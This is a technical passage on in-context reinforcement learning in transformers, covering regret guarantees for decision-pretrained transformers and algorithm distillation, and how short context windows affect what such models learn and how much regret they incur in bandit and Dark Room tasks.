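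Theorems 12 and 13 cover tasks with states and episodes. The source algorithm is UCB-VI, which counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It estimates the task from these counts, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and works out a policy backwards from the last step of the episode. The transformer in Theorem 12 reproduces the soft version of this algorithm exactly with 2H + 8 layers, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The depth grows with H because the backward calculation has to go through the steps in order. It does not depend on the number of episodes, K, because attention can average over the whole record within a layer, but the width of the network grows like K².

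Theorem 13 gives a regret bound of order

H²√(SAK) + H³S²A + T² √(log(GT/δ)/N),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The table compares the three results, with N chosen so that the imitation error matches the term containing √T or √K.

| Source or target algorithm | Training | Layers | N needed, without constants and logarithms | Effect on N of doubling the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | AD | order √T | A³T^6.5 | × 90 |
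| Thompson sampling | DPT | order √T | ρA³T^4.75 | × 27 if ρ stays the same |
| UCB-VI | AD | 2H + 8 | K³H⁴S³A²(K² + HS²A) | × 8 for small K, × 32 for large K |

Theorem 13 is far from practical use. At the dimensions of the Dark Room test, it would require about five million numbers per token and about 10²⁷ pretraining histories. Even with perfect imitation, the term H²√(SAK) is about as large as Lee and colleagues' bound for the same run. Both results are informative only for very long runs, but the amount of pretraining Theorem 13 requires also rises steeply with the length of the run.

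The guarantee for AD is also limited because Theorem 6 compares the model only with its source algorithm. If the source algorithm has linear regret, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to do better.

### Later constructions

Researchers have since shown that transformers can carry out other reinforcement learning algorithms. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that this theory typically keeps the full interaction history in the input. They calculate that the memory needed for Lin and colleagues' bandit constructions grows in proportion to TdA. Zhao and colleagues' own construction compresses the history, but only for estimating the value of a fixed policy.

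Lin and colleagues assume that a task stays the same throughout a run. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) drop this assumption in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. They use dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best action at each moment rather than with one fixed policy. If the rewards change J − 1 times, by a total amount Δ, their bound is of order

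min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T },

ignoring logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of changes, this still grows like √T. LinUCB, in contrast, can have linear dynamic regret, because it gives old rewards as much weight as new ones.

The transformer achieves the bound by imitating an algorithm that uses only recent data and restarts when it detects a change. The transformer itself still takes the whole T-step record as input, in several copies, rather than a short context window, and it masks the outdated parts during its calculation. It can therefore use windows of many different lengths, which a model with a fixed window can't do.

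The theorem also contains the factor T²√ρ that appears in Theorem 6. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi state that N of order T³ log T is enough, but this appears to assume that ρ and log G hardly grow with T. At the required accuracy, their network has a hidden layer whose width grows like T⁴. Lin and colleagues' formula for the covering number would then raise the required N to at least order T⁷, even with ρ = 1.

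Other work concerns temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating how much reward a given policy will earn from each state. It compares the current estimate for a state with the reward that follows plus the estimate for the next state, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer with a simplified form of attention can do this in context. If φ_j describes state j, R_(j+1) is the reward that follows and γ is the discount on future reward, each layer makes the update

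w ← w + (α/n) Σ_{j=0..n−1} (R_(j+1) + γ wᵀφ_(j+1) − wᵀφ_j) φ_j,

where wᵀφ_j is the estimated value of state j and α is the step size. When they trained a three-layer model on randomly generated tasks, its weights came to match the ones in the proof.

The input has one column for each of the n transitions in the sum, so the construction keeps every transition it uses. However, n doesn't have to equal the number of steps since the start. The result holds for any sequence of n transitions because Wang and colleagues prove only which calculation the network performs on its input, and they trained on a window that slides along a longer trajectory. The network estimates values and chooses no actions, so there is no regret to bound.

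*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends this approach to choosing actions. Liang and Lai show that a single attention block can carry out SARSA, which applies temporal-difference updates to the values of actions, and actor-critic, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. They also prove that training converges to the right weights for SARSA if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. Lin and colleagues assume that training finds the best-fitting weights rather than proving it.

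This construction doesn't need every transition since the first episode. For SARSA, the input contains the n transitions of the latest trajectory and a vector w of d numbers, which holds what the agent has learned so far. The block outputs an updated w, the agent uses it to collect a new trajectory, and the new transitions replace the old ones in the input. With d = 10 and n = 100, the input is a table of 32 rows and 101 columns, however long the agent has been running. Zhao and colleagues count the memory for this method as proportional to the number of transitions, but that number covers one trajectory, not the whole run.

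To use the smaller input, the agent has to carry w from one update to the next, which a standard transformer with a sliding window does not do. Liang and Lai prove that the block performs the right update, and in their experiments the resulting policies approached the best achievable returns on new tasks. They do not prove a regret bound, so how much reward an agent loses while it learns remains an open question.

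## Checking whether the history fits

A reader can check the full-history assumption with a simple count. At step h of episode k, an agent has (k − 1)H + h − 1 transitions behind it, so at the last step of a run of K episodes it has KH − 1. If each transition takes m tokens and the current state takes one more, the model needs room for

m(KH − 1) + 1

tokens. This number must not exceed the context window, and it must not exceed the longest context in pretraining either.

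### Tokens and transitions

The value of m depends on the design. Lee and colleagues use one token per transition, and Lin and colleagues use two. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) uses three, with separate tokens for the observation, the action and the reward. A window of 240 tokens therefore holds 240 transitions in the first design and 80 in the last. Ma and colleagues give an AD model a window of this size in a version of Dark Room with 20-step episodes, so the window holds four episodes, not the twelve you would get by counting each token as a transition.

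A paper's equations can be misleading about how much history the model uses. Laskin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues write the training objective for AD as if the model predicted each action from the entire history, but their implementations use a fixed number of recent transitions. The window size is usually in an appendix, if the paper gives it at all.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows why the pretraining length needs a separate check. An agent pulls the arms of a bandit 50 times, acts at random for a delay period in which it receives no reward, and then pulls the arms another 50 times. In pretraining the delay lasted 50 steps, so each history had 150 transitions, or 450 tokens. One AD model had a window of 900 tokens. A run with a 200-step delay has 300 transitions and needs 898 tokens, so it fits in the window, but it is twice as long as any history in pretraining. The model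 did substantially worse with delays of 100 and 200 steps than with the 50-step delay. It uses learned position encodings, and those beyond position 450 had probably received no training.

### Counts for published experiments

The table gives all lengths in transitions. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. For Laskin and colleagues, the table uses an assumed window of four episodes, the upper end of the range they found necessary. For Ma and colleagues' grid and robot tasks, the table uses the length of one source history as the length of the run.

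| Experiment | Run | Window | Longest pretraining context | Run divided by the smaller limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, five-armed bandit | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues, linear bandit | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues, Dark Room | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Laskin and colleagues, Dark Room | 20,000 | 80 | 80 | 250 |
| Laskin and colleagues, Dark Key-to-Door | 50,000 | 200 | 200 | 250 |
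| Ma and colleagues, Dark Room | 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 12.5 |
| Ma and colleagues, Dark Key-to-Door | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Ma and colleagues, Meta-World | 10,000 | 400 | 400 | 25 |
| Ma and colleagues, bandit with 200-step delay | 300 | 300 | 150 | 2 |

Only Lee and colleagues' two bandit experiments pass this check. In the five-armed bandit, K is 500 and H is 1, so the pretraining datasets contain KH transitions, as Corollary 6.2 requires. The length of the run therefore meets the guarantee's requirement, though the guarantee still depends on Assumption 1.

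In their Dark Room experiment, the history no longer fits from the third episode onwards. The model's good results there are consistent with this, because one successful episode is enough to reveal the goal. The same mismatch occurs in Miniworld, a 3D environment where the agent looks for a box of a certain colour. The pretraining datasets each hold one episode of 50 steps, while the online test runs for 40 episodes.

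Lee and colleagues don't say what happened to the older episodes in Dark Room. Their published procedure never removes any, and their description of the experiment gives no rule for choosing which transitions to keep. The model may have received only the latest episode, a sample from all of them, or even the whole dataset, since a network without position encodings has no obvious limit on its input length. The code they link to is the place to check. The theorem doesn't cover the run in any of these cases, because 100 transitions would not have been the full history, and the whole dataset would have been far longer than any input in pretraining.

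### Context lengths in algorithm distillation

Laskin and colleagues tested their models for 1,000 episodes in the Dark Room family and for 160 episodes in Watermaze, a 3D maze with a hidden platform. Their tables of settings don't include context lengths. According to the main text, the context-size test used Dark Room, but the graph's caption names Dark Key-to-Door. Episodes last 20 steps in Dark Room and 50 in Dark Key-to-Door, so a four-episode window could hold 80 transitions or 200. The ratio in the table is 250 either way, because it compares 1,000 episodes with four. If the Watermaze model also had a four-episode window, its run was 40 times as long as the window.

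The training procedure departs from the theory even before the context window is full. Lin and colleagues assume that every context in pretraining starts at the first step of a history, but Laskin and colleagues sample stretches from random points. In one Dark Key-to-Door experiment, Laskin and colleagues took every tenth episode from histories of 2,000 episodes, which left 10,000 transitions per history. With a window of 200, only about one stretch in 9,800 would begin at the first step. When the context holds ten transitions, the model has therefore learned to predict what the source algorithm does ten transitions after an unknown point, usually long after the algorithm began learning. At the start of a new task, however, ten transitions in the context are all the experience the agent has.

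A saved history may leave out some of the experience the source algorithm learned from. In the main Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door experiments, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately. The copies learned together, so the actions in one history also reflect what the other 99 experienced. Even a window that held one complete history would contain only about 1% of the experience behind the recorded actions. Keeping only every tenth episode also leaves out experience, since the source algorithm learned from the episodes in between.

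This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' assumption that the source algorithm uses only the record and the current state. The data are also not compliant, because the missing experience contains information about the task. A reader should therefore check both what the source algorithm learned from and how much of the saved history fits in the window.

Ma and colleagues also train on histories from 100 parallel copies. They argue that AD performs posterior sampling, because an ideal model satisfies

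P(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M),

where x is the history, M is a task and P(a | x, M) is the probability that the source algorithm takes action a. They point out that a sliding window removes information needed to infer the task. But the formula doesn't give AD the regret bounds of posterior sampling, even with the full history. Posterior sampling follows the optimal policy for the task it draws, whereas the formula uses the source algorithm's actions, which may be poor. If the source algorithm learned only from x, the sum reduces to the source algorithm itself, as in Lin and colleagues' framework.

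### Whether a short window can hold a learning algorithm

If an AD model can read only four of its last 1,000 episodes, its rising performance might come from a much simpler method than the source algorithm. The goal stays in the same place throughout a task, so the model could search until it finds a reward and then return there in every later episode. Its average return would rise and stay high, as in Laskin and colleagues' graphs. By the end, thousands of transitions would have left the window, and the model would be relying on its last few successes. The source algorithm, in contrast, accumulates the effects of all its experience in its weights.

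A transformer trained only on expert behaviour failed to improve in context in most of the environments, even though its window was as long as the AD model's. This shows that the training data need to include exploration and failure, but it doesn't settle whether the AD model learns the way the source algorithm does. Such data could teach a model only to search for the goal and then return to it.

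Another of Laskin and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain by this simple rule. They filled the context with behaviour from different stages of the source algorithm's training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The AD model improved on the behaviour from every stage until it was close to optimal, and it got there faster when the starting behaviour was better. This looks like gradual policy improvement, although averaging over 100 runs can turn sudden jumps at different times into a smooth curve.

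The bandit experiment gives clearer evidence of learning. Laskin and colleagues trained an AD model on histories from UCB, which, like LinUCB, favours rarely tried arms. The better arms were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in testing. The model still did almost as well as UCB, so it can't simply have memorised which arms tend to be good. But each run had only 100 pulls, so a modest window could hold the whole history. The experiment therefore can't show what a model can learn when most of its history is missing.

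A model with a short context window can implement a learning algorithm in the sense of a rule that improves its actions using recent experience. Whether it can reproduce a particular source algorithm depends on what information that algorithm needs from the history. An algorithm that makes small changes to its current policy may need little more than the last few episodes, which show both the policy and its results. UCB needs the number of times it has pulled each arm since the start, and a window of 200 transitions generally can't provide those counts after 50,000 pulls. Lin and colleagues' guarantee requires the model to match the source algorithm given the full history, and a rising learning curve is not enough to establish that.

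### Agents with long contexts

Language-model agents have much larger windows, but their episodes can be much longer too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents for deep research, in which an agent answers a difficult question through many rounds of reasoning, using tools and reading the results. Some episodes exceeded 256,000 tokens. A window of one million tokens would hold at most three episodes of that length, and a run of 40 would need more than ten million tokens.

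For such agents, m varies, because a short command takes up far fewer tokens than a long web page. The reader therefore has to measure the tokens per episode from records of the agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning substantially increased the number of tool uses per episode, so a measurement from before this training could be much too low. Even if the history fits, the theorems may not apply to a language model, because it may not have been trained to predict optimal actions or to imitate a learning algorithm.

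For small tasks with compact encodings, the context window is no longer the main obstacle. A window of 256,000 tokens holds 2,560 episodes of Lee and colleagues' Dark Room at one token per transition, or about 850 at three. Their 40-episode test would fill less than 2% of the window at one token per transition. Designers would still have to pretrain the model on datasets as long as the run.

A run that fits in the context can still be too short for the general regret bounds to be informative. At the dimensions of Dark Room, Goo and Hong's bound needs at least five million transitions, which would take up five million tokens at one token per transition and 15 million at three.

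## What the model computes when older transitions are dropped

Once its context window is full, a transformer bases each action on the current state s and a window W of the last w transitions. The full history is D = (U, W), where U contains the older transitions that the model no longer sees. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues prove a theorem for a model that reads only W, but their definitions determine what such a model computes if it fits its pretraining data perfectly. What it computes depends on whether those data are complete short records or pieces of longer ones.

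### Why a window is not compliant

A learning algorithm's full history is compliant because it contains all the information the algorithm has about the task. If the first half is missing, the actions in the second half still reflect what the algorithm learned from the first, so those actions themselves provide information about the task.

Let α(a | U, W_(<j), s) be the probability that the algorithm chooses action a, where W_(<j) is the part of the window before step j. For a reader who has only the window, the probability of the next action is an average over possible pasts:

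P(a_j | s_j, W_(<j), τ) = Σ_U P(U | s_j, W_(<j), τ) α(a_j | U, W_(<j), s_j).

Although the algorithm's own probabilities, α, don't depend on the task τ, the weights do, because different tasks tend to produce different pasts. The left-hand side therefore depends on τ in general, which violates the definition of compliance.

The earlier bandit has two equally likely tasks. The left arm wins with probability 0.6 in task 1 and 0.4 in task 2, and the right arm has these probabilities swapped. An agent chooses its first arm at random, then repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. The window holds only the second pull, which was a loss on the left arm.

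The loss by itself lowers the probability of task 1 to 0.4. But the agent must have chosen left because it had just won on the left or just lost on the right. Each of these outcomes has probability 0.6 in task 1 and 0.4 in task 2, so the choice of left is as much evidence for task 1 as a win on the left. The choice and the loss therefore cancel out, and the probability of task 1 is 0.5. The full history also gives 0.5, whichever of the two earlier outcomes occurred.

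Other rules for the second pull give the same window a different meaning:

| Rule for the second pull | Probability of task 1 after a window with one loss on the left |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.40 |
| Repeat after a win, switch after a loss | 0.50 |
| Switch after a win, repeat after a loss | 0.31 |

All three rules are compliant over the full history, and each can produce every possible one-pull window. Pretraining on these windows gives a different model for each rule, whereas Proposition 6.4, if it applied to them, would imply the same model for all three. The cancellation behind both Proposition 6.4 and Theorem 1 fails because the action probabilities now depend on the task.

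Suwandi (2026) similarly assumes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that one policy generates the training data in every task. He warns that this may fail when the demonstrator has information about the task that is missing from the record. Dropping old transitions creates this situation for an ordinary learning algorithm, because its actions depended on transitions that are no longer in the record. In tasks with several states, even the first state in the window can be informative, because the agent's earlier actions led there.

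### Complete short datasets and windows from longer histories

In Lee and colleagues' main Dark Room experiment, each pretraining dataset is 100 steps of random play with nothing before it. These data are compliant, so the model learns the usual posterior, with one factor for the outcome of each transition. When the model later receives a window from a long run, it applies the same formula, as if the agent had experienced only those w transitions. The factors are still correct, since an outcome depends only on the task, the state and the action. But the window omits the outcomes in U, and the formula doesn't use anything the agent's choices reveal about them. After a loss on the left arm, the model puts the probability of task 1 at 0.4, even if the agent was following the repeat-after-a-win rule, under which task 1 is the true task in half of such cases.

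Theorem 1 can still match this model to a posterior sampler that is missing the same data, but the regret bounds don't cover that sampler.

A model pretrained on windows from longer histories learns a different formula:

P(τ | W) ∝ P_pre(τ) × Π_{j in W} P_τ(s′_j | s_j, a_j) R_τ(r_j | s_j, a_j) × Σ_U P(U | τ) Π_{j in W} α(a_j | U, W_(<j), s_j).

The sum covers every possible history that leads to the window's first state. It is large for tasks in which the algorithm would often have learned to act as it does in the window. The model therefore uses recent actions as evidence about the dropped transitions. In the bandit example, it recovers everything the dropped pull revealed about the task.

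This can go wrong when the actions are the model's own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record, but not given the prize's location, has to choose a box at random. It then assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it chose, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They fix it by leaving the probability of the model's own action out of the posterior and updating only on the outcome, as in the formula for complete short datasets.

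With a truncated history, neither formula is exactly right. The model's recent actions carry some information about U, because part of U was still in the window when the model chose them. But the formula for windows treats these actions as if the source algorithm had chosen them with its full memory. Suppose that late in learning the source algorithm pulls the better arm nine times out of ten, and a DPT model has learned from windows taken at that stage. On a new task, the model pulls left at random and loses. It then weighs task 1 at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and task 2 at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which gives task 1 a probability of 0.86 instead of the correct 0.4. The model will probably pull left again and count that pull as further evidence for task 1.

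Pretraining on early stretches of the history would help if the model could detect the start of a task, but Laskin and colleagues sample stretches at random, which makes this difficult.

One of Lee and colleagues' own experiments appears to use non-compliant data of this kind. They ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 Dark Room tasks and drew the pretraining datasets from those episodes. Each dataset holds only 100 transitions, so one from episode 900 leaves out the 899 earlier episodes that shaped the agent's behaviour. PPO is a compliant source, as they call it, only if each dataset starts at the beginning of the run. The model pretrained on this data still performed about as well as the standard one. In Dark Room, a single reward identifies the goal regardless of why the agent went there, so evidence from the actions may make little difference.

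### What algorithm distillation learns from a window

The formula of Ma and colleagues describes an ideal AD model as a posterior-weighted average of the source algorithm's action probabilities. With the full history, this average reduces to the source algorithm, φ, because φ(a | D, s) is the same for every task and the posterior probabilities add up to 1:

M(a | D, s) = Σ_τ P(τ | D, s) φ(a | D, s) = φ(a | D, s).

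For example, if φ chooses left with probability 0.8, a posterior of 0.7 and 0.3 over two tasks gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8. Any other posterior gives the same result, so a model with the full history can imitate the source algorithm without inferring anything about the task.

With only the window, the ideal model becomes

M(a | W, s) = Σ_τ P(τ | W, s) Σ_U P(U | W, s, τ) φ(a | U, W, s).

When older transitions are dropped, the posterior over tasks no longer cancels, because the task affects which earlier transitions are likely. The model imitates the source algorithm's average behaviour over all earlier histories consistent with the window. If the training windows come from random points in the history, this average also covers earlier histories of different lengths.

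*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version of this result. A student that imitates a better-informed teacher learns the teacher's policy averaged over everything consistent with what the student observes.

An average of good policies can be a bad policy. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent can open one of four doors. The first door gives a reward of 1, but opening it requires a fixed code that the agent has to learn by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One of them, which changes from episode to episode, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student that imitates the teacher without this knowledge learns to pick an unlocked door at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It would do better to use the code, but the teacher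 never demonstrates that.

AD can fail in a similar way. A source algorithm that has found the best arm mostly stops exploring, so its later history contains few examples of searching for it again. Usually the recent pulls still show which arm it was. In Ma and colleagues' bandit with a delay, random actions without reward replace these pulls. When the window contains only these random actions, every arm is equally likely to have been the best, so the average gives them all the same probability. Ma and colleagues report that their short-window model had to explore again after the delay.

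The average can also be useful. Lee and colleagues trained an AD model for comparison with DPT, using a context of 100 transitions. They trained it to predict the source algorithm's actions 100 episodes later, which worked better in Dark Room than predicting 10 or 50 episodes ahead. If the source algorithm has nearly converged by then, its actions are close to optimal, and averaging them over the tasks consistent with the context gives nearly the same target as DPT.

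In some cases the average changes nothing. *RAIL* (2026) shows that a student can match its teacher exactly if, given what the student observes, the teacher's action is independent of the teacher's extra information. The rule "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" meets this condition with a window of one transition. UCB generally doesn't meet it with any fixed window, because it uses counts since the start.

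### How much information is missing

Write q(a | U, W) for the target given the full history and q̄(a | W) for its average over possible pasts, with the current state included in W. Let m(a | W) be any model that reads only the window. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to m is the average of log(q/m) when actions come from q. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Since

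log(q/m) = log(q/q̄) + log(q̄/m),

averaging over histories and target actions gives

E[KL(q ‖ m)] = I(a; U | W) + E[KL(q̄ ‖ m)].

The term I(a; U | W) is the conditional mutual information between the target action and the dropped data. It measures how much knowing U would reduce uncertainty about the target action, given W. The other term is never negative and is zero when m equals q̄, so the smallest achievable average divergence is I(a; U | W). Neither more training data nor a larger network can reduce this minimum. Suwandi calculates the same kind of lower limit for models that predict the environment's responses rather than an agent's actions.

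A longer window can lower this limit. The chain rule for mutual information, which appears in *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016), implies that adding one older transition x to the window W lowers the limit by I(a; x | W). This amount is never negative, but it is zero if x adds no information about the target action a beyond what W contains.

In the same two-armed bandit, the first two pulls are now chosen at random, and Thompson sampling is the target for the third. If the window contains only a loss on the left arm, the best prediction gives left a probability of 0.4. With the first pull included, the target probability of left is either 0.5 or 0.31, depending on that pull. Averaged over all histories, the missing information is about 0.019 nats.

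This puts a lower limit on ε in Lin and colleagues' Assumption A. The assumption bounds the logarithm of an average ratio, which is at least as large as the average of the logarithm. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, so

ε ≥ E[KL(q ‖ m)] ≥ I(a; U | W).

The assumption must hold at every step, so ε has to be at least as large as the missing information at the worst step.

Theorem 6 multiplies √ε by T². If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two agents can't differ by more than T. Ignoring constants, and with the distribution ratio ρ at its minimum of 1, the theorem is informative only if

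T² √I(a; U | W) < T, or I(a; U | W) < 1/T².

In the bandit example, √0.019 is about 0.14, so the bound exceeds the trivial cap in any run of more than seven steps. For the bound to stay below the cap in a 200-step run, the missing information would have to be less than 1/40,000 at every step. Preserving a regret bound of order √T requires ε to be at most about 1/T³, which is 1/8,000,000 for the same run.

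Regret can be low even when the bound is uninformative, because KL divergence counts every difference between the model and its target, including differences that don't affect reward. For example, if two routes to a goal are equally short and the window doesn't show which one the source algorithm tends to take, the missing information is positive, but both routes earn the same reward.

### Searching a room

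A simplified version of Dark Room shows how small the actual loss can be. The room has 100 cells, one of which contains the goal. In each episode the agent can search any 20 cells and receives a reward of 1 if the goal is among them.

An agent that remembers which cells were empty searches 20 new ones each episode. It is equally likely to find the goal in any of the first five episodes, so it needs three on average. An agent that forgets the empty cells has a one-in-five chance of finding the goal in every episode, so it needs five on average. About a third of the time, it still hasn't found the goal after five episodes.

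A window that holds the last few episodes gives intermediate results. If it holds m unsuccessful episodes, the agent can rule out 20m cells and choose at random from the rest.

| Past episodes in the window | Chance of finding the goal in each episode once the window is full | Average number of episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

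These figures apply to an agent that rules out only the cells in its window, as a model pretrained on complete short datasets would. A model pretrained on windows from longer histories could do better if its source algorithm searched in a fixed order. Suppose the source algorithm always starts at the top and searches two rows of ten cells per episode. An unsuccessful search of rows 5 and 6 then implies that rows 1 to 4 are also empty. With a window of one episode, the model could continue at row 7 and still find the goal in three episodes on average. But if the model began a new task in rows 5 and 6, it would rule out the 40 cells in rows 1 to 4 without having searched them.

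We can calculate the missing information by dividing the room into five blocks of 20 cells and having the source algorithm search the remaining blocks in random order. In the fourth episode, an agent that is still searching has two blocks left if it remembers everything and four if it remembers only the last episode. The divergence is log(4/2), or about 0.69. Since 40% of runs are still searching at that point, the average over all runs is about 0.28. If each choice of block counts as one step, Theorem 6 without its constant allows a loss of at least 840 units of reward over 40 episodes, although the maximum possible reward is 40. The actual loss from the one-episode window is about 1.2, because finding the goal takes an average of 4.2 episodes instead of 3.

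Once the agent has found the goal, it no longer needs the older record of empty cells, as long as a visit to the goal remains in the window. The target action is then the same with or without U, so the missing information is zero. A short window can therefore be enough in this kind of task.

The window still has to reach back to the last success. Suppose the agent receives its reward once per episode, at step g of one episode and step g′ of the next. To keep the earlier reward in the window until it reaches the goal again, the agent needs H − g + g′ transitions, which is at most 2H − 1. Two episodes are therefore enough for an agent that succeeds every time, and three are enough if it fails once in between. This fits Laskin and colleagues' finding that AD needed contexts of two to four episodes, with the first signs of learning at about one episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent starts each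 episode at a random position, so it may take longer to reach the key than it did last time. A one-episode window can then lose the record of the key's location before the agent gets there.

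## How much regret a limited window costs

We can calculate exactly how much regret a short window causes in the earlier bandit with two equally likely tasks. The left arm is better in task 1 and the right arm in task 2. In each task, the better arm wins with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so each pull of the wrong arm lowers the expected reward by 0.2 units.

### Two bandits and one integer

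A win on the left arm multiplies the odds of task 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a loss divides them by 1.5. On the right arm, a loss multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a win divides them. Every pull therefore moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by ln 1.5, and a single integer n carries all the evidence: the number of pulls that favoured task 1 minus the number that favoured task 2. The posterior probability of task 1 is

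1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ),

and posterior sampling pulls the left arm with this probability.

Suppose task 1 is the true one. The left arm then wins with probability 0.6 and the right arm loses with probability 0.6, and either result is evidence for task 1. Whichever arm the agent pulls, n rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4, an average rise of 0.2 per pull. The agent pulls the wrong arm with probability 1/(1 + 1.5ⁿ).

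With the full history, n keeps rising and mistakes die out. By a standard result on random walks, n spends five steps on average at zero and at each positive value, and 5 × 1.5^(−|n|) steps at each negative value. Multiplying these times by the error probabilities gives the expected number of wrong pulls over an unlimited run:

5/2 + 10 × Σ_{n≥1} 1/(1 + 1.5ⁿ) ≈ 17.2.

The regret is therefore about 3.4, however long the agent runs.

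Now let the agent treat its last w pulls as its whole record, as a model pretrained on complete short datasets would. The integer n then counts only those pulls, so its average stops rising at 0.2w. For w = 10 the average is 2, and 37% of the time n is zero or negative, which means that the window contains no net evidence for the true task. If k of the ten pulls favour task 1, n is 2k − 10, so the agent errs with probability

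Σ_{k=0..10} C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k) / (1 + 1.5^(2k−10)) ≈ 0.348,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k pulls out of ten. This error rate never falls. The same calculation for w = 100 gives 3.3%.

| Window | Wrong pulls once the window is full | Regret after 1,000 pulls | Regret after 10,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.8% | 70 | 697 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 9.0 | 68 |
| Full history | falls towards zero | 3.4 | 3.4 |

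An agent that chose arms at random would have a regret of 100 after 1,000 pulls, so a window of ten reduces regret by less than a third.

Both limited windows give linear regret, but the slope falls very fast as the window grows, so knowing that regret is linear is of little use without knowing the slope. Lengthening the window from 100 pulls to 200 cuts the error rate by another factor of ten, and with a window of 1,000 pulls the agent errs about once in eight billion pulls.

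The slope depends on the gap between the arms' success rates. If the rates are 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, each pull gives about a hundredth as much information. An agent with a window of 100 then pulls the worse arm 48% of the time, as often as an agent with a window of one does when the rates are 0.6 and 0.4. A √T guarantee has to cover such tasks, because the gap in the hardest bandit for a run of T steps shrinks like 1/√T. As T grows, a fixed-length window eventually holds almost no evidence about which of that bandit's arms is better.

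### Why exploration starts again

In the two-bandit example, pulling either arm gives information about both. In most bandits, an arm's rewards give no information about the other arms, so a short window causes a different kind of mistake.

Suppose the agent's prior treats the two arms' success rates as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent has settled on an arm that wins 60% of the time. As it keeps pulling this arm, the last pull of the other arm eventually drops out of the window, and the posterior for the other arm returns to the uniform prior. A draw from that prior beats the draw for the good arm with probability about 0.4, so on average the agent goes back to the other arm within two or three pulls.

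One pull of the worse arm is rarely enough for the agent to settle on the better one. After a loss, the chance that the agent picks the worse arm again falls to about 0.16, and after a win it rises to about 0.64. Eventually the agent has enough losses on record to settle on the better arm, but those losses later drop out of the window and the cycle restarts. The agent therefore pulls the worse arm at least once every w + 2.5 pulls or so, for as long as it runs. An agent with the full history also returns to the worse arm occasionally, but at ever longer intervals, because it keeps the evidence from earlier pulls.

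Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, proved an upper bound on this cost. They studied Thompson sampling that uses only the last w rewards. If the bandit doesn't change, their bound on the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm is of order

T ln w / (gap² × w),

where the gap is the difference in average reward between the best arm and its closest rival. For a fixed w this is linear in T. With a gap of 0.2 and a window of 10,000, it comes to about 2.3% of all pulls, ignoring constants. The smallest window in their simulations was about nine pulls in a bandit with ten arms, so it could not hold even one pull of each arm. The algorithm explored far too much and ended with a larger regret than it had with longer windows.

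Trained networks also differ in how well they recover what they have forgotten. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train transformers to adapt in context. One version attended to the full history, another to the last 40 records in each layer, and a third emptied its context after every 32 records. A record is one step's observation plus the previous action and reward. The guarantees for DPT and AD don't cover this kind of training, but the tasks are similar to those in earlier experiments.

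| Task and measure | Full history | Last 40 records per layer | Context emptied every 32 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Key-to-Door, doors reached in 500 steps | 27.4 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| MazeRunner, share of goals reached | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| CountRecall, accuracy | 0.998 | – | 0.680 |
| T-Maze, success rate | 1.000 | – | 0.514 |

In MazeRunner, the agent makes one long attempt at a maze and needs almost nothing beyond its recent records, so forgetting adds almost no regret. In Dark Key-to-Door, it has to find the key and the door again after forgetting them. In the T-Maze, it sees a cue at the first step, walks down a corridor of 128 cells and must then turn the way the cue indicated. Exploring can't recover the cue, so an agent that empties its context does no better than chance. Re-exploration is thus the milder outcome, but it is possible only when the lost information is still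 available in the environment.

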